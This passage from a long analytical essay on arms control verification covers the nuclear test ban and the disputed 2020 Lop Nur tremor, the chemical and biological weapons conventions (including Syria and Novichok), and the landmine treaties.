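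Experts disagree about whether other governments accept the American definition. Liang writes that all the negotiating parties understood the ban this way, and the Arms Control Association attributes the same understanding to the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, argue that there is no agreed definition, and that the negotiators did not write one because the line between permitted and banned activity is technically hard to draw. Both could be partly right, since the negotiators may have shared an understanding without writing it down. A government accused of breaking the ban could then exploit the lack of a written definition.

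Very small tests posed no such problem under the 1974 treaty, which allowed tests of one ton and 1,000 tons alike. A complete ban moves the disputed boundary from 150 kilotons, where explosions are obvious and only their size is in doubt, to yields so small that outsiders may not notice a test at all.

In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Spring (1999) argued that the main problem with verification was that nobody could verify a ban on the smallest explosions. The Heritage Foundation published the paper days before the US Senate rejected the treaty. Spring pointed out that earlier administrations had sought a treaty that allowed explosions below a threshold for this reason. He thought the monitoring system would make matters worse by giving people false confidence, because they would treat a lack of evidence of testing as evidence that nobody had tested. He added that enforcement would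 fall to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China could veto any action against themselves.

A treaty could ban only tests large enough for the network to identify. But such a threshold would bring back the problem of measuring yields, and it would allow tests just below it, which a government might find useful.

### The tremor at Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 DiNanno, the under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in the western desert. The United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT. DiNanno also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had hidden its testing by decoupling.

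Decoupling means setting off the device in a large underground chamber instead of packing it tightly in rock. The air gap weakens the shock reaching the surrounding ground. In an American test in a salt dome, the signal fell to that of an explosion about 70 times smaller, the largest reduction on record. In hard rock, the expected reduction is a factor of 20 to 40, according to a 2012 US National Academies report cited by Liang. China's known tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, although Rodgers and Bermudez think the salt lake there makes the area well suited to decoupling.

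Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, later said that a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75, which was consistent with a single explosion and not with an earthquake or mining. The Semipalatinsk formula converts that magnitude to about 5 tonnes for an ordinary test, or about 110 to 220 tonnes for one decoupled, or muffled, by a factor of 20 to 40. These estimates are rough because the formula comes from much larger explosions at a different site. They suggest that the American account is physically possible, but only if China decoupled the explosion.

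Other evidence was inconclusive:

- The CTBTO found two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below 500 tonnes, and could not determine their cause from its data alone.
- NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found strong compressional waves, as an explosion would produce. It warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.
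- Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one tunnel area from March 2020 and from three days after the event. They saw no significant change, but China could have used another part of the site.

China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited an early CTBTO statement that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. He said this "fully demonstrates" that the charge was baseless, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). The statement does not show this, because the network cannot rule out a test that small. Spring predicted this mistake 27 years earlier. The United States has not proved its case in public either, though it may have secret evidence.

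The magnitude 2.75 tremor at Lop Nur led to an accusation of cheating under the ban. It would have been of no interest under the 1974 ceiling, which allowed even a test of several hundred tons. The discovery of SS-23s in Eastern Europe had shown how useful a ban can be when everyone agrees on what has been found. Governments could not agree on what had been found at Lop Nur, so the clarity of the rule did not help much.

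### Whether very small tests matter

The military value of a secret test depends on its size. The National Academies' report, as Liang summarises it, distinguished three levels. An "unboosted" weapon does not use fusion fuel to increase the power of its fission explosion.

| Size of test | What a country could learn |
|---|---|
| Barely supercritical | Some safety questions, problems in design software, whether some unboosted designs work |
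| Under 100 tons | Safety of warheads, development of low-yield unboosted weapons |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Improved designs, validation of some untested ones, proof that compact weapons work |

A test of 100 to 500 tons is therefore both useful and too small for the network to identify reliably. Larger tests might be hidden by decoupling, which means muffling the explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. In theory, reducing the seismic signal by a factor of 20 to 40 would make an explosion of 10 to 20 kilotons look like one of 500 tons. But a larger explosion needs a larger chamber, and a country would have to dig it and dispose of the rock without being detected by satellite. It also couldn't be sure in advance how well the muffling would work.

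The Trump administration considers the tests militarily important. According to The Washington Times (2026), DiNanno told a Senate committee in March 2026 that Russia and China were testing "at yield" and that this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Rodgers and Bermudez write that China might want such tests to develop weapons below 10 kilotons for a regional war, and smaller warheads so that more fit on a missile. They also consider less threatening explanations. China might have been checking the safety of its warheads, studying how to detect other countries' secret tests, or conducting an experiment that went wrong. An American safety test in 1957 unexpectedly produced a 500-ton explosion.

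Defenders of the ban reply that the United States can do without such tests. It has conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, compared with China's 45 by Liang's count or 64 by Rodgers and Bermudez's. Spring warned in 1999 that the United States could not keep its arsenal safe and reliable without testing. According to the Arms Control Association (2025), successive administrations have since concluded that it can. That conclusion covers existing designs and is less informative about new ones.

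If American scientists have little left to learn from testing and Chinese scientists have much more, the United States would lose from a general return to testing, which is why Rodgers and Bermudez oppose one. Secret tests would also be more valuable to China than to the United States. By Nitze's standard, such tests matter if they are militarily significant. A handful of tests below 100 tons probably would not be. A long series of tests of several hundred tons each is more likely to be, though each additional test would give the network another chance to detect one.

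As a fallback if the administration insists on testing, Rodgers and Bermudez suggest an agreement that permits very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, with open monitoring. This would turn the ban back into a ceiling. They accept that it would weaken the norm against testing somewhat, but prefer it to unrestrained secret testing. Seismic readings alone could not enforce the ceiling, because the decoupling factor could be anywhere from 20 to 40, which leaves the yield uncertain by a factor of two. The parties would need measurements like those made in 1988, at the sites they now keep most secret.

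### Threats to resume testing

When Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT in 2023, Russian officials cited America's failure to ratify and warned that Russia would test if the United States did. On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear at first whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. A few days later he told CBS News that Russia and China were testing underground, and Putin ordered officials to prepare proposals for possible Russian tests. That autumn the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the CTBT.

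American officials had already debated nuclear testing in 2020 as a way to gain leverage over Russia and China in arms talks, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026). In 2026 the administration put more emphasis on the alleged Chinese tests. Yeaw argued in August that they justified preparing to resume explosive testing, according to Salem's *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (2026). DiNanno had said in March that no decision had been made. As of October, no country was openly violating the ban.

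So far the administration has also spent money on detecting small tests. On 30 September the NNSA, the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons complex, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel, with seismometers, gas samplers and other instruments nearby, to learn how to recognise a decoupled explosion (NNSA 2026). Better models may let the United States detect smaller tests, but they cannot by themselves persuade governments that distrust American intelligence.

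Access to test sites might help verify compliance with a limit or ban. In October, CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had held preliminary talks about visiting each other's nuclear facilities, an idea China had raised, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026) adds that Washington was willing to discuss including test sites, but that China still refused any talks that might limit its nuclear build-up. China's foreign ministry denied that the two countries were discussing such visits, according to Feshchuk's *Эксперт оценил планы США и Китая по взаимным визитам на ядерные объекты* (2026).

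A visit now could not establish what happened in June 2020, because any short-lived radioactive traces would have decayed. Regular visits, with instruments close to the tunnels, could make a future hydronuclear test much harder to pass off as a subcritical experiment. The Arms Control Association has urged the nuclear-armed states to agree on such measures without waiting for the CTBT to enter into force. Civil society groups proposed the same thing in 2005, but some governments dismissed it as premature.

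## Chemical and biological weapons: bans where the materials have civilian uses

Chlorine disinfects drinking water and goes into plastics. In April 1915 the German army released it from cylinders near Ypres, in the first large gas attack of the First World War. No government could agree to abolish chlorine, so the states that finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 had to ban chemical weapons without banning most of the chemicals. American inspectors at Votkinsk had to tell a banned missile from a lawful one that looked like it, but a banned drum of chlorine differs from a permitted one only in what its owner plans to do with it.

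### A definition by purpose

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article II treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes.

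The condition about types and quantities matters because inspectors cannot observe intentions. If a waterworks uses a tonne of chlorine a week and stores three tonnes, the quantity fits the purpose. A hundred tonnes at an army base that treats no water would not fit, and the army would have to explain it.

The definition also covers munitions specifically designed to release toxic chemicals, filled or not. An empty rocket built for nerve gas is therefore a chemical weapon, and an inspector can recognise it much as she would a banned missile.

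The Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals for four groups of purposes: peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks; military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including riot control. The law enforcement exemption has caused particular trouble. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol related to the anaesthetic fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where Chechen gunmen were holding more than 800 people. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia could call this a police operation, and the treaty's members did not vote until December 2021 to declare the use of such aerosols inconsistent with law enforcement.

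### Lists, declarations and inspections

This broad definition covers far more than inspectors could check, so the negotiators added three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to guide inspections. The schedules, which the OPCW (2019) published in updated form, "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so an unlisted poison is still illegal if somebody keeps it as a weapon.

The *Annexure on Chemicals* from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention lists having little or no permitted use as one criterion for placing a chemical in Schedule 1. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with more civilian uses. The authority's guide, *Chemical Industry Inspections*, describes a fourth category, plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

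| Category | Examples | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Strict limits on quantity, regular inspection of declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks and of mustard gas | Yearly declarations and inspections above set quantities |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which industry makes in bulk | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year, inspections above 200 |
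| Other organic chemicals | Much of the ordinary chemical industry | Declarations from plants making more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of certain types |

Inspectors therefore most closely inspect the chemicals that civilians need least. Chlorine is in none of these categories because it is too common to list and is not an organic chemical.

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has to declare its chemical weapons and the factories that made them. OPCW inspectors check the declaration, secure the stocks and watch their destruction. Companies report their production to their own government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. Inspectors visit some of the plants to check that the figures are right and that the plants aren't making any Schedule 1 chemicals.

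The treaty also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not, a right Washington gave up in the INF talks. The host cannot refuse, but it can cover sensitive equipment and take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them inside. A drum of chemical ingredients is much easier to move in that time than an SS-20 missile. In the treaty's first 25 years, no government asked for such an inspection. Governments may have feared that an inspection that found nothing would clear a guilty state, or that the accused would demand one in return.

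### The one-tonne ceiling inside the ban

Doctors use some Schedule 1 chemicals, and armies need small amounts to test masks and detectors. The ban therefore allows each state to hold Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, but caps its total holdings at one tonne and the amount it acquires each year at one tonne. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out these rules.

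One tonne is a large amount of poison but a very small amount for fighting a war. The United States declared nearly 30,000 times as much. If all 193 members held their full tonne, the combined 193 tonnes would be less than 0.3 per cent of the stocks that members have declared and destroyed.

The annex also makes it hard for a state to use its one-tonne allowance for breakout. The state must do most of its production at a single small facility, where each reaction vessel can hold at most 100 litres. The combined volume of all vessels larger than five litres may not exceed 500 litres. Production lines may not be set up to run continuously. The state must describe a new facility to the OPCW 180 days before the facility starts work, and inspectors check the inventory to verify that production has stayed below a tonne.

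Other approved facilities can make up to 10 kg a year. A laboratory making less than 100 g a year for research or medicine does not have to declare it to the OPCW. But because the rules also limit places and equipment, anyone who finds a 1,000-litre sarin reactor can identify a violation without adding up the national total. Tags would similarly have let inspectors identify an illegal mobile missile without counting them all.

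Even these rules interfered with medicine. States normally have to give 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad. Members later waived this period for 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, if the recipient needs it for medical or diagnostic purposes.

### From 72,304 tonnes to none

In 1989 President Bush offered to destroy 98 per cent of the American chemical weapons stockpile within eight years of a treaty taking effect, and to keep the rest until every country capable of making such weapons had joined. In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. Other governments objected to a treaty that would let some countries keep weapons that everyone else had to renounce. In May 1991 Bush dropped his demand to keep the last 2 per cent, and the 1990 agreement never came into force.

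Russia, which inherited the Soviet stocks, declared roughly 40,000 tonnes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Russian and American stocks together came to about 70,000 tonnes. Capping each country at 5,000 tonnes would have eliminated about 60,000 of that, so a ban eliminated roughly 10,000 more. The ban's larger benefit was probably that more countries would join, because zero was the only low limit that could apply equally to many parties. An equal ceiling of 5,000 tonnes would have allowed every member without a stockpile to build one, and an unequal ceiling would have repeated the complaint about the 2 per cent.

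The United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition at Blue Grass, Kentucky, on 7 July 2023, and the OPCW (2023) confirmed that nothing remained of the stockpiles its members had declared. Later that month the OPCW reported that it had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes in total.

Destroying chemical weapons took much longer than cutting up missiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention originally set a deadline of 2007, ten years after it came into force. Members extended it to 2012, but Russia and the United States, which had large stockpiles, missed that date by five and eleven years. Other members tolerated the delay, largely because the weapons were declared, guarded and open to inspectors. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined the treaty.

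### Syria's rockets and its chlorine

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, the Associated Press (2026) reported, and had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals by the following summer. The OPCW could not confirm that the declaration was complete and kept asking about the gaps for more than a decade.

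Syria's new government opened the country to inspectors after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In May 2026 inspectors visited several undeclared sites. The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered* reports that Syrian teams working with the OPCW had located more than 70 rockets and bombs, along with ingredients for sarin. According to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

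In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Fadel Abdulghany of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. The munitions alone do not quite prove that, since a government fighting a civil war might lose track of a depot. But forgotten rockets do not explain the 2017 attack at Khan Shaykhun, where Assad's forces used sarin again when Syria was supposed to have none.

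The finds included hexamine, which is also used as fuel tablets for camping stoves. Abdulghany describes it as a stabiliser in Syrian sarin and a technical signature linking the government to earlier attacks. Hexamine on its own is not evidence of a weapons programme, but finding it alongside sarin ingredients and rockets helps to identify who made the gas.

Violations involving chlorine were even harder to prove because Syria could lawfully own it for civilian uses. After a helicopter dropped two cylinders of chlorine on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people, investigators had to show that the cylinders had been used as weapons and identify who had used them. They studied chemical samples, medical evidence, flights in the area and damage to the buildings. The OPCW's team blamed the Syrian air force in January 2023, almost five years after the attack. Syria and Russia rejected the finding.

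| Object | Innocent explanation | What it took to show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket built for sarin | None, if the owner had not declared it | Finding it |
| Hexamine | Camping fuel, plastics | Finding it with sarin ingredients or in traces of sarin |
| Chlorine cylinder | Water treatment | Proving that someone had used it as a weapon |

A ban therefore makes violations plain when the object is a rocket, but mostly not when it is chlorine, which has civilian uses. Seeing an object proves a breach only if there is no innocent explanation for it. INF missiles met that condition, apart from disputes about ownership and range, because a missile like the Pershing II has no civilian use.

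Even after the rockets were seen, Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and that its recent findings needed careful checking, free of politics. The ban did not help anyone find the rockets while Assad was in power. They were discovered after a change of government, as the SS-23s in East Germany had been. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, still does not expect a fully accurate declaration. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Katoub partly blames Israeli air strikes that hit chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall.

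The treaty survived Syria's cheating. The United States bombed Syria after the attacks of 2017 and 2018, and members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but no country withdrew from the treaty. Members restored those rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 of the newly found bombs, the first such destruction there since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

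### Novichok and the unlisted agents

A ban that lists specific chemicals gives chemists a reason to make ones that aren't listed. Defining the banned weapons by their purpose is supposed to prevent this, and the Novichok agents are the best test of whether it does.

Soviet chemists began developing the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s. The Russian authorities jailed one of them, Vil Mirzayanov, for revealing the programme in the early 1990s. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules nevertheless left the Novichoks out. In March 2018 attackers smeared one on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that held the poison.

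The definition worked in law, because using the agent on Skripal was a breach whether or not the schedules listed it. Russia denied any involvement and did not argue that unlisted agents were allowed. Under a treaty that banned only listed agents, it could have made that argument too.

The lists still mattered in practice because declarations and routine inspections are based on them. A laboratory could make an unlisted Novichok without reporting it under the Schedule 1 rules. In November 2019 members added the Novichok families to Schedule 1, their first additions to the lists, and the change took effect in June 2020. That August the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. OPCW laboratories found that his blood contained a nerve agent that resembled two of the newly listed groups but was not on the list.

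The poisoners may not have chosen an unlisted agent to get around the new rule. They may have had the substance for years, and using an unlisted agent gave Russia little legal benefit when it was denying everything. They may have cared more about whether hospitals could identify it. The case does show that chemists can vary a molecule faster than 193 governments can amend a schedule.

Listing an agent also has drawbacks, since publishing its structure may help someone make it. But it is much harder, though not impossible, to give an innocent explanation for having a listed agent with no commercial use. In 2016, for example, Iranian chemists reported that they had made tiny amounts of several Novichok-type agents, the kind later used in Salisbury, for the permitted purpose of helping laboratories recognise them.

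Neither poisoning was militarily significant in Nitze's sense. Inspectors looking for tonnes of a chemical will not notice the few milligrams needed for a murder, and a sample from a patient does not show who made the poison. Governments have had to rely on police work and intelligence, and then on penalties. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council in 2023. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Salisbury Novichok and over a chemical that it believes killed Navalny in 2024 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks*, 2026).

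### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines what it bans by purpose, prohibiting germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades, explains in *The BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that this wording covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet. But the Convention has no inspectors or equivalent of the OPCW, and it does not require members to declare their laboratories. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

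Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the Convention and then expanded its programme. From the mid-1970s much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that was officially part of the civilian drug industry. It employed tens of thousands of people, and some of its plants did make vaccines and medicines.

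In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Convention. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurs in livestock. The American biologist Matthew Meselson thought for years that this explanation might be true. He led a team to the city after the Soviet collapse and found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day. The team estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores.

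A weight limit like the one-tonne ceiling in the Chemical Weapons Convention would make little sense for biological agents, because small quantities can kill dozens of people and anyone with a fermenter can grow more from a vial. Being able to regrow them so easily also makes a ban harder to verify, because a country that destroys its stockpile can still replace it within weeks.

Biopreparat is also a difficult case for Nitze's argument about hidden missiles. He expected the bases, crews and tests of a secret SS-20 force to reveal it. Biopreparat needed a far larger organisation, which the Soviet Union kept partly in plain view. Satellites could photograph the factories, but a factory that grows germs for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

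Defectors provided information about the programme that satellites could not. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the work. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four of the programme's sites. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine work, including chambers for testing aerosols, but their hosts had an explanation for each item. The visits strengthened the suspicion but did not force an admission. In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to exchange visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Western inspectors never got into Russia's main military laboratories.

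The ban had some value even without inspection. Guthrie argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and that the Convention had a major part in this. The treaty's influence is difficult to separate from generals' doubts about weapons that are slow, unpredictable and dangerous to their own troops, though those doubts did not stop Moscow from developing them.

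### Why verification talks failed, and where they stand

From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations when another member suspected a violation. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheaters and would expose defence research and companies' trade secrets. Washington had raised similar worries about Soviet inspectors in 1987, but under the missile treaty inspectors could at least expect to recognise a banned object once they found it. A fermenter also has civilian uses, so inspectors who saw one might not be able to tell whether it was being used to make weapons.

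Supporters of the protocol replied that visits would make cheating harder even if they proved little. The American objection about defence research had some substance. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to see whether a terrorist could do the same. It made only harmless bacteria, and the government said the work was defensive, but a foreign inspector would have had to take that on trust.

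Members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to examine measures, "including possible legally-binding measures" (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). The group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised most of the recent objections. But the United States has also questioned the reference to legally binding measures, and in February 2026 it proposed limiting verification to the articles that ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many other members wanted wider coverage, and some wanted to include the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes.

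The Biological Weapons Convention's promise of exchange for peaceful purposes is one of the hardest subjects in the talks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a dispute between states that want easier access to biological materials and equipment and states that want to keep the right to refuse exports. The INF negotiators did not have this problem, because no state was seeking access to the Pershing II missile for peaceful use.

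By the end of August, members had agreed at least informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Everything agreed so far remains provisional until they accept the whole text. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

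Success would not bring inspectors soon either, because members broadly agree only that the 2027 conference should set up another working group to discuss verification. Guthrie reports that some delegates already wonder whether another forum would work better, and he considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice. The protocol bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession, so investigators would start with a suspected outbreak rather than with production equipment such as fermenters.

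## Anti-personnel mines: restrictions on use and a complete ban

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when somebody steps on it or touches a tripwire. The amended mines protocol of 1996 restricts which mines armies may use and how they may lay them, while the Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the whole class. The protocol lets a state own as many lawful mines as it likes, but like a cap on numbers, it leaves the weapon legal, so an observer who finds a mine still has to work out whether anyone has broken the rules. Mines are therefore a good test of whether a ban sets a clearer norm and whether that clarity changes what governments do.

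### Two rules for the same mine

The protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers incendiary weapons. Its main rules for anti-personnel mines are technical:

- A mine must contain enough metal for an ordinary detector to find it, equivalent to 8 grams of iron in one piece.
- If aircraft or artillery scatter the mines, no more than 10 per cent may still be live after 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 after 120 days.
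- Soldiers may lay longer-lasting mines by hand, but only in an area that they fence, mark and watch.

If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 can lawfully be live after a month and up to ten after four months. Deminers still have to search the whole field, because they don't know where the live ones are. The protocol also excuses an army from fencing and guarding a minefield if enemy action makes this impossible. A photograph of a mine in a field is therefore weak evidence of a violation. An investigator would need to know how the mine got there, how much metal it contains, whether the field was fenced and why the guards left.

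Campaigners wanted a complete ban, but the talks on the protocol worked by consensus, and the states that used mines most would not agree to one. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, went ahead without them. At the end of a conference in Ottawa in October 1996, he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty, and 122 countries did so in December 1997.

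Members of the Ottawa Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, and they cannot exempt themselves from any article.

Even the complete ban allows some mines. A Claymore mine, which sprays steel balls in one direction, is lawful if a soldier fires it by hand but not if a tripwire sets it off. Members may also keep some mines for training. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 62 members do, and Bangladesh and Finland each kept more than 12,000.

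The Convention has no standing inspectorate. A member that suspects another can ask it for an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, as Thailand did in July 2025 after mines injured its soldiers on the Cambodian border. Thailand said Cambodian troops had recently laid the mines, while Cambodia said they were old and on its own side of the border. A British mine expert judged from photographs that they had been in the ground for no more than a few months. As with the SS-23s in Eastern Europe, the dispute was about when the weapons had arrived. Cambodia denied laying the mines. Under the protocol, it could have argued instead that its minefield was lawful.

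### How stigma is supposed to work

The campaigners expected a ban to change opinion as well as law. Most people can understand "no mines", but few will follow an argument about self-destruction rates, which also implies that some mines are acceptable. Once the public associates the weapon with maimed farmers and children, any government that uses it has to justify doing so, whether or not it has joined the treaty. Manufacturers lose customers, and allies become reluctant to help. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have since borrowed this approach.

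The campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997, before governments had signed the treaty. The record since then looks impressive at first:

| Measure | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 122 signatures in 1997 | 162 parties in December 2026 |
| Countries producing mines | More than 50 at some time | 12 in 2025, of which four appeared active |
| Stocks held by non-members | About 160 million in 1999 | Perhaps under 50 million in 2025 |
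| States with mined land | 99 in 1999 | 57 in 2024 |
| UN vote supporting the treaty | 142 to 0, with 18 abstentions, in 1997 | 173 to 1, with 14 abstentions, in 2024 |

In addition, 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. This shows that members kept their promise, but the theory of stigma also applies to countries that made no such promise.

The fall in non-members' stocks is much weaker evidence than it looks. The campaign's researchers once estimated that China had 110 million mines. In 2014 China told them it had fewer than five million, but they don't know how China counted. If the 1999 total used the older estimate, the new Chinese figure accounts for at least 105 million of the apparent fall of about 110 million. China may have destroyed many mines, or the older estimate may have been too high.

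Production data also provide little evidence about states outside the Convention, because 36 of the 40 countries that have stopped making mines are parties to it. The other four are Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States.

The decline in trade is the best evidence that anti-personnel mines became stigmatized. At least nine states outside the treaty, including China, India, Russia and the United States, formally halted exports. From 1999 until late 2024, Landmine Monitor never conclusively documented one state transferring anti-personnel mines to another, although deminers in Afghanistan found Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000. Landmine Monitor credits the campaign against mines and the stigma created by the treaty. The treaty cannot have caused all of the decline, because the United States halted its exports in October 1992, five years before the signing, though the wider campaign may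 have had some influence even then. Giving up exports is also easier for a government than giving up mines for its own army.

Casualty figures are harder to interpret. The recorded total fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, but Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 for 2025, the highest since 2020. The Associated Press's *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, together half the total. Neither country has joined the treaty. In Syria, many of the victims were civilians returning home after the war.

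These totals include unexploded shells and bombs as well as mines. Of the 6,279 casualties recorded for 2024, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, three times as many as in 2020. Improvised mines, mostly the work of armed groups that cannot join the treaty, caused 2,077. A ban on states can reduce the number of mines that armies lay, but it has much less effect on armed groups that make their own.

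### The United States outside the treaty

American policy has changed with almost every president:

| Year | American policy |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Exports stop |
| 2014 | Obama ends production and rules out use except in Korea |
| 2020 | Trump allows use anywhere if the mines destroy themselves |
| 2022 | Biden largely restores Obama's limits |
| 2024 | Biden sends mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | The Pentagon lifts Biden's limits |

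Obama and Biden both moved towards the Convention without joining it, as the theory of stigma predicts. But the Convention's influence was easy to reverse. In 2020 the White House said Obama's limits could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage". Mutalov (2024) points out in *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* that Biden's transfer of mines to Ukraine broke his own policy. In its December 2025 memo, the Pentagon ordered officials to recommend a new policy within 90 days.

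The mines protocol had a steadier influence. When Trump loosened American rules on mines in 2020, the Pentagon still cited its obligations under the protocol and kept to them. The Washington Times (2020) reported that all new mines had to destroy themselves within 30 days, and that officials put the chance of one remaining active at six in a million. If accurate, that is far lower than the one in 1,000 the protocol allows. India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and South Korea have also accepted the protocol while staying out of the Convention, so the weaker rule binds several of the armies that matter most.

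States that accept the protocol do not always obey it. Russia is a party, but it has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022.

American forces hardly used anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the Gulf War of 1991, even when their own rules allowed it. The stigma against mines could explain this, since most of their allies had joined the ban. The kind of wars they fought could also explain it, because patrols hunting insurgents have little use for minefields.

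### Did states give up a weapon they no longer wanted?

A sceptic could attribute much of the treaty's success to obsolescence rather than stigma, arguing that armies had better weapons by the 1990s and were happy to scrap mines. Several commanders later expressed similar views. In January 2024 Leonīds Kalniņš, the head of Latvia's armed forces, said there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines". He added that mines did little against armoured troops and that minefields needed guards around the clock. In December 2024 Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that his country did not need to leave the treaty to defend itself.

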